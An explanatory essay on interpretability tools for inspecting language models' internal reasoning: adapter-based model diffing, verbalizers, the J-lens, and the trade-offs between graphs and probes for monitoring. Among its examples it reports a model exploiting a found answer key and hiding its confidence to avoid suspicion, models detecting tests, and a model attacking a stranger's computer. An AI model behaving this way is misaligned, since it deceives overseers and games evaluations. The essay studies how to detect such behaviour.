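### Comparing a reasoning model with its base model

Developers usually make a reasoning model by training an existing model further. An investigator may want to know what that training changed, such as whether it taught the model to hide its use of hints. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for such questions and compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same model after training on DeepSeek R1's reasoning.

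An ordinary transcoder imitates a whole MLP layer. Their version, called an adapter, imitates only the difference between the two models' MLP layers. With T for the adapter,

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

The resulting model uses the base model's MLP layers, the reasoning model's attention layers and the adapter's features. Every feature therefore represents a change that training made in the MLP layers.

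The difference was much simpler than the full computation. Each layer needed an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 in typical transcoders. Without an adapter, the combined model's most likely token differed from the reasoning model's at 28.5% of positions. The sparsest adapter reduced this to 13.6% and the densest to 9.2%.

The combined model could also write thousands of coherent tokens by itself. Its answers were as long as the reasoning model's, and it typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added. This is a demanding check because small errors can build up over a long answer.

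Hu and colleagues then used attribution graphs to study why reasoning models so often write "Wait". They traced the word to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Without these features, the combined model's answers were less than half as long, yet accuracy didn't fall on three of the four benchmarks. Suppressing the features in the reasoning model itself also shortened its answers but slightly reduced accuracy.

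These results suggest that much of the visible hesitation in a model's reasoning does little to improve the answer, even though readers tend to take "Wait" as a sign that the model has detected a problem. A particular "Wait" could still matter, because an average over a benchmark can hide a few cases in which it led the model to correct a mistake.

An adapter graph is quicker to read than an ordinary one because few features are active. But making one requires the weights of both models and a trained adapter, which took about 380 million tokens of reasoning text to train here. The graph can also miss how the model reached a particular answer. If the base model could already work backwards from a suggested answer, that step would happen in the base model's MLP layers and have no adapter feature.

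Most of the changes from reasoning training also had no obvious connection with reasoning. When a language model sorted a sample of 7,000 features, it classed 8.6% as directly related to reasoning behaviour, another 37% as responding to technical content such as mathematics and code, and around 48% as features that any language model might have.

### Turning internal activity into words

Several newer methods describe a model's internal activity in text, so nobody has to label features. An activation verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's internal vectors and describes what they represent. It learns to do this from examples with known answers, such as the text the other model was reading or a hidden instruction it had received. The activation oracles in the Opus 4.6 system card work on the same principle.

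In one of Astral Codex Ten's examples, Mythos Preview accidentally found an answer key. The verbalizer's description of the model's internal activity included the idea that a very confident answer would "look suspicious". The model then gave the correct answer with low confidence. If the description is right, an investigator can read in one sentence the kind of motive that a chain of thought can leave out.

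However, the description may be wrong. A verbalizer can make things up when it lacks information, and nobody can inspect how it reached its conclusion. It may also fail to recognise misbehaviour unlike anything in its training. An investigator who uses the description to check a model's written reasoning therefore has to verify the description too.

One part of a natural language autoencoder turns the internal vectors into text, and another checks that text by trying to recover the vectors from it. If the text leaves out too much, the recovery will be inaccurate. This rewards informative descriptions, but a description could still contain a false detail that makes little difference to the recovered vectors.

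The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words a vector in a middle layer makes the model more likely to say later. It doesn't need a model to write a description of the vector. Researchers calculate how small changes at that layer affect the output, then average the result over many texts so that it doesn't depend on one context.

The lens can reveal a step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude is asked to name the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens picks out "France". If researchers replace that concept with "China", Claude names China's currency instead. This resembles the experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California, but it doesn't require a transcoder or a graph.

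An improved version, the J++ lens, appeared in October 2026. It sorts a layer's vectors into clusters, calculates a separate result for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each one. The weighting mostly serves to discard clusters that give poor readings. In tests reported by Anthropic, the J++ lens identified intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. The code is public, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration for the open model Qwen3.6-27B, which is larger than most models outsiders can build graphs for.

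On the cosine problem, an investigator could read the lens at every layer just before the model writes the 8. If "4", "divide" and "0.8" appeared in that order, the investigator would have evidence within minutes to suggest backward reasoning. But the lens lists concepts without connecting them, so it can't show whether the "4" came from the user's suggestion or from the 4 in 23,423. It may also miss steps that no single word describes, such as Haiku's feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

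The tests differ most in when the work has to be done:

| Test | Access needed | Work before the first case | Work for each further case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the hint | Prompts and replies | Almost none | A few hundred replies |
| Linear probe | Internal vectors | Labelled texts for each concept | Almost none |
| Steering | Ability to change internal vectors | A direction and suitable strengths | Replies at each strength |
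| Adapter graph | Weights of both models | Training the adapter | Reading a sparse graph, then interventions |
| Verbalizer or lens | Internal vectors | Training the verbalizer or calculating the lens | Minutes, plus a test of what it suggests |
| Attribution graph | Weights | Training the transcoder | Hours of reading, then interventions |

For some open models, public transcoders and lenses remove most of the preparation, so the main work is reading the graph.

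### Whether a graph is worth the hours

People who use graphs can accept everything in that table and still object that it leaves out the hardest part of the work, which is finding the right cause to suspect. Varying a hint, training a probe and steering all start from a suspected cause. In the poem study, the graph revealed a plan that Lindsey and colleagues hadn't expected. They also argue that such methods can sometimes flag concerning reasoning that isn't clear from a model's responses.

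Verbalizers and lenses weaken this argument because they can also suggest causes. But they give the investigator a description or a list of words, while a graph also shows how the steps might connect, and each connection is a separate prediction that an experiment can refute.

Critics reply that the practical question seldom requires so much detail. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and would instead try to solve safety problems directly, measuring its progress by experiment. Nanda knows the method well, having contributed to the joint report on attribution graphs four months earlier.

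In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the problem researchers care about. He points to Anthropic's work on models that recognise when they are being tested, where simple steering did better than more complex methods. Astral Codex Ten says that sparse features also generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection.

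Whether reading a graph saves time depends on how many possible causes there are to test and whether the graph narrows them down. Suppose an investigator can think of N possible causes for a suspicious answer, one of them is right, and each takes half an hour to test. Testing them in random order takes (N + 1)/4 hours on average. Reading a graph takes three hours. If the graph is useful, it leaves two candidates, which take another 45 minutes on average to test. If it isn't, the investigator still has the full list to test.

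With 12 possible causes, simple testing takes 3.25 hours on average, so even a graph that always worked would save no time. With 40 causes, simple testing takes 10.25 hours, and a graph that always worked would cut this to 3.75 hours. But Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, starting with a graph takes about 10.9 hours on average for 40 causes, slightly longer than simple testing, and the two methods break even at 50 causes.

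These numbers assume that the right cause is on the list. If it isn't, testing the list will never find it, while a graph still might. So which method is better depends largely on how often investigators fail to think of the real cause. They almost never overlook a planted hint, but they may often overlook the reason a model attacks a stranger's computer, though a long transcript also makes it harder to know which token to graph.

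It makes sense to start by changing the prompt and, if that explains nothing, to use a lens or verbalizer to get ideas. A graph is worth building when those ideas fail, when two explanations predict the same replies, or when the investigator needs to know how the model combined several influences. A graph would be a poor way to test whether a hint mattered at all.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

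The team that developed attribution graphs has moved towards more immediate uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) describes the team's earlier aim as fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, by decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. Circuit tracing belongs to that earlier programme, and Jack Lindsey was the first author of the study of Haiku that made the method widely known.

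The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also still does basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction rather than only that of components.

Lindsey gives the decline of written reasoning as one reason for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. As more of the reasoning happens inside the model, monitors that read only text will miss more of it. Lindsey therefore wants to improve and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity.

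Attribution graphs are badly suited to monitoring, because a graph of one token takes a person hours to read. A monitor has to check every response as the model writes it, so it needs something closer to a probe, which uses almost no compute per token and gives a score that software can act on. Graphs could still help people design a monitor, for instance by showing which features are worth watching.

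The recent incidents are another reason to use graphs. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decisions. Investigators can work out much of the latter by changing the context and rerunning the model. Finding out what the model was "thinking" is closer to what graphs were designed for, and an attack on a real organisation can justify spending days reading them, which a routine check can't.
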